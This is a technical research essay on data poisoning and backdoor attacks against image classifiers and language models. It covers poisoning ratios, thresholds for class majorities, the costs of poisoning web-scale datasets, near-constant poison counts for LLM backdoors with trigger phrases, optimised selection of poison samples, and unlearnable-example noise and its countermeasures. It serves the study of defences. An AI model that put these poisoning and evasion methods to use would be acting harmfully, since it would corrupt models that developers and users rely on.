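Published attack settings are hard to compare because some papers report the poisoned share of the whole training set and others report the poisoned share of one class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) defines both, as the "poisoning ratio" and the "class poisoning ratio". *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (2023) describes its attacks by the class ratio, whereas *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, uses the overall ratio. For an attack on the dog class of CIFAR-10, a class ratio of 10% could mean 500 altered dog images or 556 relabelled images from other classes, while an overall ratio of 10% would mean 5,000 images of either sort.

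The benchmark tests overall rates from 0.1% to 10% on CIFAR-10. The table converts them into poison fractions for a single target class, and adds Tiny-ImageNet for comparison:

| Overall rate | CIFAR-10, altered in place | CIFAR-10, relabelled | Tiny-ImageNet, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 1% | 17% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% | 67% |
| 5% | 50% | 33% | 91% |
| 10% | 100% | 50% | 95% |

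A 1% attack poisons only a small share of the target class on CIFAR-10, but two-thirds of it on Tiny-ImageNet. On GTSRB, relabelling 5% of the data makes the target class 47% poison if it is the largest class and 90% if it is the smallest, so even within one dataset, the poisoning rate alone doesn't show whether clean samples are still the majority.

At the benchmark's highest poisoning rate, 10%, slightly more than half of the target class may be poisoned. *BackdoorBench* describes the usual practice as choosing the samples to poison at random from the whole clean dataset. On CIFAR-10, a 10% rate would select about 500 dogs and 4,500 other images. All 5,000 would be labelled "dog", alongside 4,500 clean dogs, so 53% of the class would be poisoned.

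*BackdoorBench* attributes the failure of some defences at higher poisoning rates to the number of poisoned samples they miss, and that of others to the number of the model's internal nodes involved in the backdoor. Defences that work class by class could also fail because clean samples are no longer the majority. Keeping the number of poisoned images at 5,000 while varying the number of target classes would be one way to test this. Poison would make up about 50% of a single target class, but only 10% of each class if spread evenly over all ten.

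### The source class and the label

A defence that works label by label, such as Meta-Sift, has only the current labels and no record of each sample's source class. The relevant fraction is therefore the share of poisoned samples in the class they are labelled as.

Zeng and colleagues relabelled 1,000 of 5,000 cats as dogs. The remaining 4,000 cats were all clean, so only the dog class was poisoned. Even if they had relabelled half of the cats, neither class would have been mostly poisoned, because the dog class would have contained 2,500 cats and 5,000 real dogs, making it one-third poisoned. Zhao and Wressnegger lowered their poisoning rate to keep most of a single source class clean, which is a different condition from Meta-Sift's requirement that most samples under each label be clean.

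If the classes are the same size and the attacker only relabels images, a single source class can't supply a majority of another class. Relabelling all 5,000 cats as dogs poisons exactly half of the dog class and leaves no cats in the training set, which would be hard to overlook. A source class that is larger than the target can supply a majority. In GTSRB, the largest class could supply the 211 images needed to outnumber the smallest and lose only 9% of its own.

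### A majority of one class and a majority of everything

The overall poisoning rate is an average of the per-class fractions, weighted by class size:

overall rate = Σ (N_k / N) · p_k, summed over the classes k

where N_k is the number of samples labelled k, N is the size of the dataset and p_k is the poison fraction of class k. An average can't be above one half unless at least one of its parts is, so an attacker with a majority of the dataset also has a majority of some class. The reverse doesn't hold.

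Jin and colleagues limit the attacker to just under half of the whole dataset, or 24,999 images on CIFAR-10. Within that limit, an attacker could take the majority of nine of the ten classes by altering 2,501 images in each, 22,509 in total.

To gain a majority in all ten classes, an attacker would have to poison more than half of the whole training set, whichever method they used. Altering images in place would take 25,010 images, as would moving images from each class to the next, which is what an all-to-all backdoor attack does. Adding new images would take more than 50,000, which is more than half of the enlarged dataset.

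Zeng and colleagues give the example of CLIP, where half the training set is 200 million image-text pairs. CLIP learned from captions and has no fixed list of classes, but in a balanced dataset of the same size with 1,000 classes, an attacker could poison the majority of one class by altering about 200,000 images.

### Why one class may be enough

A 1,000-image base set selected equally from the classes of CIFAR-10 contains 100 images labelled "dog". An attacker could poison the majority of the dog class by altering little more than 5% of the dataset. If all 100 dog images in the base set came from that poisoned majority, 10% of the base set would be poisoned. By comparison, eight bad images in a thousand were enough to defeat the backdoor remover I-BAU.

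That 10% is an inference and an upper limit. Zeng and colleagues didn't test a class that was more than half poisoned, so their results don't show what Meta-Sift would select from one that is, say, 75% poisoned. They also didn't run any other defence on the base sets from half-poisoned classes.

One could test this directly by altering 60%, 75% and 90% of one class in place, using Meta-Sift to select 1,000 images, and giving those images to I-BAU and Neural Cleanse. The attack success rate on separate triggered images would show whether those defences still worked. The test could then be repeated with the same number of poisoned images spread over all ten classes. If concentrating the poisoned images in one class is what defeats the defences, they should fail in the first test but still work in this one.

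The number of classes also limits how much of the base set one class can contaminate. In a dataset with 1,000 classes, a balanced base set of 1,000 images contains one from each, so an attacker who controls one class could spoil only 0.1% of it. With more classes, an attacker can poison the majority of one class by altering a smaller share of the dataset, but that class also fills less of the base set. To save computation, Zeng and colleagues split ImageNet into subsets of ten classes instead of running Meta-Sift on all of it at once. Each class then supplies 100 images to the base set, while the attacker still needs only about 641 altered images, now 5% of the subset.

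The base set for GTSRB kept the class proportions instead of taking the same number of images from each class. The smallest class would then supply about five of 1,000 images. If the attacker had more than doubled that class by relabelling images, it would supply about 11, because the defender would calculate the proportions from the poisoned data. Eleven poisoned images could be enough to defeat I-BAU, whereas five might not be.

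### What the class sizes reveal

The methods leave different traces in the number of samples per label. On CIFAR-10, a defender would find these counts once the attacker had the majority of the dog class:

| What the attacker does | Images or labels changed | Labelled "dog" | In each other class | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabels other images as dogs | 5,001 | 10,001 | about 4,444 | 50,000 |
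| Adds new images labelled "dog" | 5,001 | 10,001 | 5,000 | 55,001 |
| Alters dogs in place | 2,501 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Exchanges labels between dogs and other images | 5,002 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |

Relabelling or adding samples at least doubles the class, which is obvious to a defender who knows that all classes should be the same size. An attacker who can change any label can avoid this with almost no extra label changes. By giving 2,501 dogs other labels and labelling 2,501 other images "dog", they keep every class at 5,000 and still outnumber the 2,499 real dogs that remain. However, this exchange does more damage to the other nine classes, which now contain mislabelled dogs, and the loss of accuracy on dogs might attract attention.

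Counting labels is also of little use when nobody knows how large the classes should be. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) rejects this defence because the clean data in its experiments was already highly skewed. GTSRB is also skewed. If an attacker relabelled 211 images as the smallest class, that class would grow from 210 images to 421, which is still less than half the average class size.

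A defender who knows exactly how many samples each class should have can count the labels to detect an attacker who relabels 5,001 images. Counting won't detect an attacker who gets the same majority by altering 2,501 images in place, because that doesn't change the size of any class.

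## What would majority poisoning cost in practice?

Zeng and colleagues consider majority poisoning a less practical way to defeat Meta-Sift, because an attacker would have to control 200 million image-text pairs to poison most of CLIP's training set. They don't estimate how much this would cost.

### Buying part of a dataset

The makers of large image collections often publish only web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures from the original websites. When a website's owner stops paying for the domain name, someone else can buy it and change what later users download. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public dataset about as large as CLIP's, or of the larger COYO-700M, for $60 a year. In LAION-400M that is about 41,000 images, at roughly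 a seventh of a cent each.

At that rate, half of LAION-400M would cost $300,000 a year, which many companies and any government could afford. But the rate doesn't hold, because a buyer starts with the domains that host the most images per dollar. Going from $60 to $1,000 multiplies the budget by 17, but the minimum share that Carlini and colleagues list for LAION-400M grows only fivefold. Long before one half, there is nothing left to buy:

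| Dataset | Released | Images | Minimum share for $1,000 | Share on expired domains | Shortfall from one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.01% | 0.29% | 172 times too few |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.05% | 0.71% | 70 times |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 0.12% | 1.19% | 42 times |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 0.10% | 1.51% | 33 times |
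| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 0.61% | 4.51% | 11 times |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 0.32% | 6.48% | 8 times |

Someone who bought every expired domain behind LAION-400M would control 2.9 million images, but a majority would be 204 million. Older datasets tend to have more dead links, but even PubFig, the worst of the 13 datasets in the survey, falls far short of a majority. To get the rest, an attacker would have to break into websites that are still running, or bribe or coerce their owners, and the cost of doing that can't be estimated from the price of expired domains.

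These prices date from 2022 and 2023. Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack on the two datasets they checked. Six datasets, including LAION-400M, have since published a digital fingerprint of every image, so a user can reject any picture that has changed. Users have a reason to skip this check, because it also rejects many harmless images. In one older dataset, 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals, mostly because websites resize and re-encode their pictures.

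Wikipedia is free to edit, but the number of articles an attacker can poison is also limited. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could get bad edits into 6.5% of the English articles in one of the snapshots that developers train on. For the other languages they examined, the estimates range from 0.95% to 25.3%, so even the highest is only about half of what a majority would require. They expect a real attacker to poison far fewer articles, because Wikipedia bans abusive IP addresses and limits how fast anyone can edit.

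### One class or one narrow concept

The CLIP example is much weaker when the attacker targets only part of the dataset. Poisoning most of one class out of a thousand would take about 200,000 altered images. Captioned image datasets have no fixed classes, but an attacker can target a concept that appears in few captions. If only 300 pictures in LAION-400M showed a certain rare breed of dog, the attacker would need to alter 151 of them for a majority.

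Lapsed domains are still a poor way to get those 151. Someone who buys one can change the pictures but not the captions, which are fixed in the published dataset, so only pictures that already have the right caption are useful. If expired domains host the same share of this breed's pictures as of the dataset overall, they host about two of the 300. To reach 151, the attacker would need one or two expired domains to happen to host most of the breed's pictures.

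Publishing new pictures avoids that limit and lets the attacker write the captions. The attacker needs 301 new pictures instead of 151 altered ones, and the attack works only if someone collects them and no filter removes them. But one person could produce 301 pictures, which is far easier than altering 200 million.

Artists can already attack single concepts with Nightshade, a tool they use to poison their own pictures against image generators. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nightshade can corrupt one prompt in the generator Stable Diffusion XL with fewer than 100 poisoned images, and that people downloaded it 250,000 times in the five days after its release. Fewer than 100 images may or may not be a majority for a given prompt, but a group of artists who all draw the same unusual subject could supply that many.

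### Getting text into a crawl

Two measurements from 2026 concern access to text, where the main cost is effort. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text an outsider could get into a language model's training data through public comment sections. They worked with pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies most of the text in several open training sets, and multiplied three shares:

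- 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they scanned had comments.
- 71.9% of the comments they inserted into saved copies of such pages survived when software reduced the page to plain text.
- 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters of Dolma 3, an open training set.

The product, 0.13%, is the chance that an attempt on a random page puts poison into the training set. It is also roughly the largest share of documents this method could poison, even if an attacker commented on every page that had comments. Poisoning a majority would take nearly 400 times as many documents, and each would still be mostly someone else's text, with a comment of about 40 words added.

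Even this upper limit may be too high. Graf and colleagues tested everything on saved pages and private copies of websites, to avoid harming real ones, so they didn't measure how many comments a live site would block. An attacker who posts in bulk needs accounts on sites that require a login, and has to get past posting limits and moderators. Online advertisements also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but they fail entirely as a poisoning method because browsers load them separately, so their text is missing from the plain text that a crawler like Common Crawl's provides.

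An attacker could perhaps poison a larger share of the text in languages with little text online. Graf and colleagues suggest that such languages are easier to saturate, though they give no figures. The Wikipedia estimates are consistent with this, since 22 of the 35 other languages were easier to poison than English.

Some opponents of AI already try to poison training data by running websites that feed crawlers endless nonsense, or text and code with deliberate errors. Zhang and Jiang traced three tools that do this and found 564 of their documents in Common Crawl. One page had also reached FineWeb, a widely used training set built from that archive. The search covered only addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit, so the true total is probably larger. The faulty code passed a public filtering procedure almost as often as real code did (93.6% compared with 95.0%). But the output of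 these tools would have to grow enormously to make up most of any general crawl.

### What the victim might notice

A drop in clean accuracy could also expose an attacker. BadNets lowered the accuracy of Zeng and colleagues' model by 11 points on CIFAR-10, but the same attack was much harder to notice on other datasets. Accuracy fell by about three points on PubFig and less than half a point on the traffic signs of GTSRB, and it rose slightly on one of three ImageNet samples.

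Poisoning every class is more conspicuous. When the attack affected 20% of each class, accuracy on the ImageNet samples fell by 11 to 15 points. An attacker with a majority of the whole dataset would presumably reduce accuracy further, although Zeng and colleagues report no accuracies for their half-poisoned datasets. Poisoning a majority of one class among hundreds is easier to hide, because average accuracy hardly changes even if the model gets that class completely wrong.

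Spot checks are a greater danger to an attacker who uses false labels. Suppose a developer looks at ten random pictures labelled "dog". If half of the class consists of trucks and horses with red squares, the chance of seeing none of them is about 0.1%. If there are only 20 such pictures among 5,020, the chance is 96%. Poisoning real pictures of dogs avoids most of this risk, since people rarely spot altered images with correct labels. It also needs only half as many poisoned samples to reach a majority, so it is the obvious choice for an attacker who can edit pictures of dogs.

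### Attacks that need only a few hundred samples

Most attackers have no reason to poison a majority of the training set, because far smaller amounts work. Carlini and colleagues simulated an attack on a CLIP-style model trained on LAION-400M, assuming the attacker bought $1,000 worth of domains. They replaced 1,000 images and left the captions unchanged. The attack succeeded 60% of the time when the aim was to make the model misclassify a particular picture, and more than 90% of the time when the aim was to make a safety filter reject a harmless one. Zeng and colleagues' example involves 200 million images, which is 200,000 times as many.

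The best evidence for language models comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very expensive to poison. Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 models from scratch:

1. They used four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave each model about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount.
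2. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. Each began with ordinary prose, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish.
3. They trained every combination three times and measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, a number that is high for nonsense.

An increase of 50 already means noticeably garbled text. With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size, while 100 documents didn't work. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect it. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens, and poisoning half of its training tokens would have taken about 310,000 times as much poisoned text.

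This is likely because the poisoned documents, though a tiny share of the total, are the only ones that contain the trigger phrase, so no clean text contradicts them. An attacker who plants a backdoor therefore already has a majority of the data relevant to it.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that switches a model from English to German. They also found it when they poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need between 100,000 and a million attempts to get 250 documents into the training data through comment sections. Automated tools can produce that much spam. The 564 documents from the anti-AI tools already exceed 250, but they wouldn't plant this kind of backdoor because they contain nonsense and errors instead of one shared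 trigger.

Poisoning a training set doesn't guarantee a lasting effect. The English-to-German backdoor slowly weakened when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text. Graf and colleagues saw a similar decline when they tried to make models prefer one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, their largest model favoured the attacker's company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After instruction training on clean data, the difference fell to 2.6 points. With a hundredth of the poison, the difference after instruction training was nearly the same, at 2.3 points.

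### Choosing the samples carefully

An attacker can also strengthen the effect by choosing better examples to poison instead of poisoning more. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B, an open language model, with three backdoors, one of which made the model refuse any request containing a certain phrase. They kept the model, clean data, trigger and number of poisoned examples fixed, and changed only which examples they poisoned. Attack success ranged from 3% to 80%.

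Such large differences arise partly because examples interact. Two examples that each work well alone may teach the model the same thing, while two weak ones may complement each other. Muhamed and colleagues therefore trained a small model to predict how well a whole set of examples would work. Its selections succeeded 30 percentage points more often, on average, than those of the best methods that score examples one at a time. The search took a few hundred trial runs of fine-tuning, so the attacker in effect substitutes computing time for access to more data. A developer who tests a model with randomly chosen poison may also badly underestimate the danger.

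For images, an attacker who chooses carefully what to poison needs far fewer than a majority. In *Diversity Matters*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) poisoned 20 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 with BadNets. The attack succeeded 81% of the time when they chose the 20 at random, and 98% of the time when they chose images that together represented the whole range of pictures in the other classes. The selection took 21 seconds and didn't reduce clean accuracy. Poisoning a majority of the target class would have required 5,001 relabelled images, 250 times as many, and could have raised the success rate by at most about two percentage points.

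### How much poison any defence could tolerate

The Lethal Dose Conjecture offers a theoretical reason to expect small amounts of poison to be enough. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* concerns a single test input, such as one photograph of a dog. Suppose that even the most efficient learning method needs n clean samples before it can reliably classify that photograph. Then, in a training set of N samples, the most poison that any defence can tolerate is about

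c · N / n

where c is a constant that the conjecture leaves open. If a particular dog is so unusual that a learner needs 1,000 clean images to get it right, then in CIFAR-10 the limit is around 50,000 / 1,000 = 50 poisoned images. The intuition is that a random draw of 1,000 images from the poisoned set will contain one bad image on average, so the learner can no longer count on seeing enough clean data. Fifty altered dogs would be 1% of their class.

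For an easy task, the limit is much higher. A program that could already sort the pictures in CIFAR-10 perfectly into ten groups would only have to learn each group's name. That takes on the order of ten labelled pictures, so the limit is on the order of 5,000 changes. Swapping the labels of half the dogs and half the cats takes exactly 5,000 changes, after which nobody can tell from the data which group is called "dog". In this idealised case, the lethal dose is therefore the same as poisoning half of each of the two classes. The harder the test picture is to learn, the further the dose falls below that.

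*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proves the relationship for several simple tasks, including this naming task and one in which every input has an unrelated label that the learner must memorise. The general statement remains a conjecture. The paper assumes a strong attacker, who knows what clean data looks like and can remove samples as well as add them.

Under the conjecture, if n stays the same, a training set 20 times larger should tolerate 20 times as much poison with the best possible defence. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents worked on every model, but they used ordinary training with no defence, so their results don't contradict the conjecture. Larger datasets could in principle make models harder to poison, but only if developers trained the models differently.

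### When a majority is worth having

A few dozen or a few hundred poisoned samples can be enough to plant a backdoor, so the main reason to poison thousands more is to get past a defence. Attackers who only want to ruin a model's accuracy on a class are an exception. Every additional false label does more damage, so they may try to falsify a majority of the labels even when there is no defence to get past.

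If the defender trains the model from scratch, an attacker has no obvious way to beat Meta-Sift without poisoning the majority of a class. Disguising the poison with noise didn't work, and neither did using very little of it. If a developer retrains only the last layers of a downloaded model, an attacker can get some poison past Meta-Sift by poisoning far less than half of a class.

An attacker can evade some other defences by changing the poison instead of adding more of it. A faint trigger often gets past Harvey, and giving some of the poisoned images random labels sometimes works against ABCS.

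Poisoning a majority can even backfire if the attacker guesses wrong about the defence. ABL detects poison more easily as the amount grows, so an attacker who relabels 5,001 images to defeat Meta-Sift may only help a developer who uses ABL instead, and also risks being caught by a spot check. With 20 well-chosen images, the same attacker could plant the backdoor in an undefended model almost every time.

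An attacker who has to acquire every sample would rarely choose to poison a majority. It makes sense mainly when the target is a small class or a rare concept, where a few hundred samples are enough, and the attacker knows that the defence relies on a clean majority. It also makes sense for someone who already supplies most of the data for a class, since they would need few extra samples.

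## When does one party already control most of the data?

Poisoning most of a dataset is hard for an attacker who has to get the samples from other people, but someone who supplies the whole dataset already has every sample and can poison 60% of them almost as easily as 1%.

### Sellers, contractors and single sources

In one documented case, a supplier delivered bad data through careless work, not an attack. Scale AI, which hires freelancers to write and label training data, ran a programme called "Bulba Experts" to train Google's AI systems. Futurism, citing internal documents obtained by the magazine *Inc.*, reports that contributors flooded it with "spam" over 11 months between March 2023 and April 2024. They submitted gibberish, false information and text generated by GPT, and many still got paid. Scale AI replied, in a statement quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025), that it had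 safeguards to detect and remove spam before anything reached customers. It is unclear whether spam ever made up most of the samples, but a contractor's own safeguards offer no protection if the contractor is the attacker.

For purchased datasets, the evidence is a threat model. Guidance from US and allied agencies, posted online by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in May 2025, lists the data supply chain and maliciously modified data as two of three main areas of risk. Further advice, covered in Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance*, includes training data and third-party services in the AI supply chain. A buyer can't infer from a dataset's size that most of it is clean if the same party handled all of it.

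One class can also come from a single source, even when thousands of people contribute to the dataset. In face recognition, for example, each person is a class, and that person may have posted nearly all the photographs in it. Researchers have tested this case by altering every photograph of certain people.

### Federated learning

In federated learning, the data stays with the participants. A server sends a model to many phones or organisations, each trains it on its own data and returns an update, and the server combines the updates. *FedGuard* (2025) proposes a defence for the hypothetical case in which most participants are malicious. It cites word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard and the training of Apple's Siri as real deployments of federated learning.

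Many defences assume that no one party controls most of the data. *ProDiGy* (2025), for instance, assumes that fewer than half of the participants are malicious, though they may know the server's method and coordinate their attack. An operator who ran 600 of 1,000 participants could outnumber the honest updates with consistent false ones.

Even a minority can control individual rounds, because the server often uses only some of the participants at a time. Suppose 40% of a large pool of participants are malicious and the server picks ten at random each round. At least six of the ten will be malicious in about one round in six. If only 20% are malicious, this happens about once in 160 rounds, or about six times in a 1,000-round training run. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) prevents this by also counting the most recent update from each participant who wasn't picked, so an overall minority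 remains a minority in every round.

If most participants overall are malicious, the server needs information from another source. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs only one honest participant, but the server must have a trustworthy dataset of its own. Trusted samples serve the same purpose in list-decodable learning, where the learner uses them to pick the right answer from a short list.

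### Owners who alter everything they publish

In the best-studied case of one party controlling all the data, the poisoner is the data's owner and the victim is someone who trains a model on it without permission. For example, a social network might add faint noise to every photograph before publishing it. People can still enjoy the photographs, but a model trained on them fails on ordinary ones. This is a clean-label attack in which the owner wants to make clean accuracy as low as possible, rather than plant a backdoor.

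Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, create the noise by solving

minimise over θ: average of [ minimum over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

subject to |δ| ≤ 8/255 for every colour value

where x is an image, y its label, δ the noise added to it and θ the parameters of a model f that the owner trains for this purpose. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the noise can change each by at most eight steps, or about 3%. The owner trains the model for a few steps, adjusts the noise to lower the loss further, and repeats this until the model makes almost no errors on the altered images.

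When a victim trains a model on the altered images, the loss drops quickly because the model can predict the labels from the noise. This leaves little error to correct, so the model never learns what dogs and trucks look like.

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, do the opposite. They take a model that has already learned from clean data, freeze its parameters at θ*, and look for noise that makes it fail:

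maximise over δ: Σ L(F(x_i + δ_i; θ*), y_i), with the same limit on the noise

In a targeted version, the noise pushes every image of one class towards a chosen wrong class, such as dogs towards cats. The published labels stay correct in both versions.

The table shows the accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-18, on ordinary test images when the owner has altered the entire training set:

| Training set | Noise | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise | Random guessing |
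|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Huang, separate for each image | 94.8% | 19.9% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Huang, one pattern per class | 95.0% | 16.4% | 10% |
| 100 ImageNet classes | Huang, one pattern per class | 76.5% | 2.7% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fowl, untargeted | 94.6% | 6.3% | 10% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Fowl, targeted | 66.6% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

An accuracy of 6.3% on CIFAR-10 is worse than guessing, which suggests that the model has learned something false. Fowl and colleagues explain this with an example in which the noise gives pictures of dogs, still labelled "dog", features that a network associates with cats. A model trained on these pictures links those features to "dog" and later calls real cats dogs. When the researchers replaced the correct labels with the wrong ones that the frozen model gave the altered images, accuracy rose to 75.7%. A victim can't do this without the owner's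 model.

Opposite objectives can produce the same failure because both put a pattern into the training images that predicts the label but is useless on ordinary images. The pattern can be very simple. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) compute their noise with a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted pixel values. Computing the noise for CIFAR-10 takes 41 seconds, compared with about 11 hours for the Fowl method, and a ResNet-18 trained on the resulting images reaches only about 13% accuracy.

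### Why altering 80% is not enough

The effect nearly disappears when the owner leaves some images unaltered. The table compares models trained on the whole mixture with models trained only on its clean part:

| Altered share of CIFAR-10 | Huang, whole mixture | Huang, clean part only | Fowl, whole mixture | Fowl, clean part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% | 93.9% |
| 40% | 93.1% | 92.6% | not tested | not tested |
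| 50% | not tested | not tested | 92.2% | 92.5% |
| 60% | 91.9% | 89.8% | not tested | not tested |
| 80% | 86.9% | 84.3% | 88.2% | 87.9% |
| 90% | not tested | not tested | 85.3% | 82.3% |
| 100% | 19.9% | none left | 6.3% | none left |

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern for eight kinds of noise. Accuracy was still 80% to 86% when four fifths of the images were altered, and 70% to 82% when nine tenths were.

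Most of this accuracy comes from the clean images. A tenth of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 photographs, enough to train a fairly good classifier, and the altered images hardly interfere. Liu and colleagues explain why with a short calculation. Let α be the altered share, L_c the average loss on clean images and L_u the average loss on altered ones. A training step of size η moves the parameters against the combined gradient, α∇L_u + (1 − α)∇L_c. If the two gradients are at right angles, as they roughly were in the experiments, the altered images have no effect on the clean loss, which changes by about

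−η · (1 − α) · ‖∇L_c‖²

When 80% of the images are altered, the model still learns from the clean ones, but at a fifth of the usual speed per step. That speed falls to zero when all the images are altered. Well before that point, the number of clean images becomes the main limit on accuracy, however long training lasts.

The one-half threshold therefore has no special importance for this attack. The swap argument relied on a conflict between the poisoned and clean data over what "dog" means. Here all the labels are correct, so a model can learn the noise from some images and what dogs look like from others without contradiction.

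An owner who wants the model to fail has to alter nearly all the data, whereas a backdoor attacker poisons only a few images and needs many clean ones to hide the backdoor by keeping accuracy high. Clean-subset recovery is of little use against such an owner. If the owner alters every image, there is no clean subset to find. If the owner alters 80% of them with the Huang method, even selecting the clean images perfectly would reduce accuracy from 86.9% to 84.3%, because the altered images still improve accuracy a little.

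The owner has to alter nearly all the data in the classes they want to protect, but can leave the other classes unchanged. When Huang and colleagues altered every bird image in CIFAR-10, a tenth of the dataset, the trained model misclassified most birds but still recognised the other classes. They then altered all the photographs of 50 people in a face collection with 10,575 identities. The trained model recognised only 16% of new photographs of those 50 people, compared with 86% for everyone else. Fowl and colleagues reduced the 16% to 8%.

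However, a few unaltered photographs posted by friends would probably weaken this protection, and it didn't extend to face verification, which checks whether two photographs show the same person. The model had learned to compare faces by training on thousands of unprotected people, and it could still compare photographs of the 50 protected people fairly well. Verification fell to roughly the level of guessing only when Huang and colleagues altered the entire collection.

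### Training on altered images anyway

A developer with no clean images to select can instead try to make the noise useless, for example with adversarial training. At every step, this method slightly changes each image in whatever way most increases the loss, then trains the model on the result. The model is thus trained to give the same answer for all images within a set distance of the one it received. These include the original clean image if that distance is at least as large as the owner's noise.

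Adversarial training brought accuracy on CIFAR-10 back to 83.0% against the Fowl poison. Much of the remaining gap to 94.6% exists because the method lowers accuracy even on unpoisoned data. This loss is much larger on ImageNet, where Fowl and colleagues cite a drop from 76.1% to 47.9% for a larger network, ResNet-50, trained on clean images. Adversarial training also takes far more computation.

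Transforming the images takes less computation. Liu and colleagues found that converting them to greyscale undid the Huang noise, giving an accuracy of 89.2%, about the same as for clean greyscale images. It did not help against the Fowl poison, where accuracy stayed at 19.4%. Heavy JPEG compression worked on both. At the lowest quality tested, accuracy with the Fowl poison was 83.1%, compared with 83.9% for clean images compressed in the same way and 91.5% for uncompressed clean images. Compression therefore removed nearly all of the poison's effect, but itself lowered accuracy by about eight points.

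UEraser, a defence from 2023, changes the images at random instead. It makes several strongly distorted versions of each image, with altered colours and textures, and trains on the one that the model gets most wrong, because a distortion that raises the loss has probably damaged the noise. In *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (October 2026), Dang, Sura and Xiong tested UEraser on six versions of CIFAR-10 in which every image had been altered. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 90.2%, compared with 91.9% on clean data. They also built a replacement that learns which distortions to use, but it did worse than UEraser on all six versions. It had adapted to one kind of noise, and accuracy on another was only 22%.

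Owners have improved their noise as well. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) introduced noise that keeps the loss low even during adversarial training. It works while the developer's training distance is small, but fails once the distance matches the size of the noise. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) proposes a stronger method, MI-UE, which makes the altered images of each class look alike to the model, so that less information about the originals gets through. The paper compares the three kinds of noise on CIFAR-10:

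| How the developer trains | Clean data | Huang noise (2021) | Robust noise (2022) | MI-UE (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.5% | 24.2% | 22.9% | 10.0% |
| Adversarial training, distance 4/255 | 89.8% | 84.3% | 39.5% | 31.8% |
| Adversarial training, distance 8/255 | 85.1% | 84.6% | 86.0% | 70.6% |
| UEraser | 93.3% | 91.4% | 69.6% | 67.1% |
| ISS (greyscale and compression) | 82.7% | 82.8% | 82.6% | 81.4% |
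| AVA, another tailored defence | 89.2% | 86.6% | 86.3% | 86.2% |

MI-UE works better than earlier methods against adversarial training and UEraser. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) describes another method that limited adversarial training to 74.5% accuracy, 21.5 points below training on the original data. But simple compression still removes almost all of MI-UE's effect, and a developer who uses AVA ends up only about eight points below ordinary training on clean data.

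Timing also favours the developer, who can wait for a better countermeasure, while an owner can't change images that other people have already downloaded. But the developer needs some clean test images to choose between countermeasures. Fowl and colleagues' victim model correctly classified 99.99% of its altered training images but only about 6% of the clean originals. Testing it on a held-out part of the same altered dataset would probably hide the failure.

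### When the developer has another source of information

An owner who alters every image in a dataset still may not control everything the model learns from, because many developers start with a model already trained on other images. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, took a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and continued its training on fully altered versions of CIFAR-10. With the Huang noise, accuracy was 61.8%, compared with 16.4% for a model trained from scratch. With another of the older kinds of noise, it was 82.7%, close to the 84.1% reached with clean images. The model had already learned to recognise animals and vehicles, so it relied less on the noise.

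Li and colleagues then designed BAIT, a type of noise for this situation. They adjust the noise until it can override the picture's content, so that a dog with the "truck" noise added is classified as a truck. BAIT reduced the pretrained model's accuracy to 14.4%. Moderate JPEG compression barely helped, and only the most extreme setting brought accuracy back to 68%, compared with 74% for clean images at that setting.

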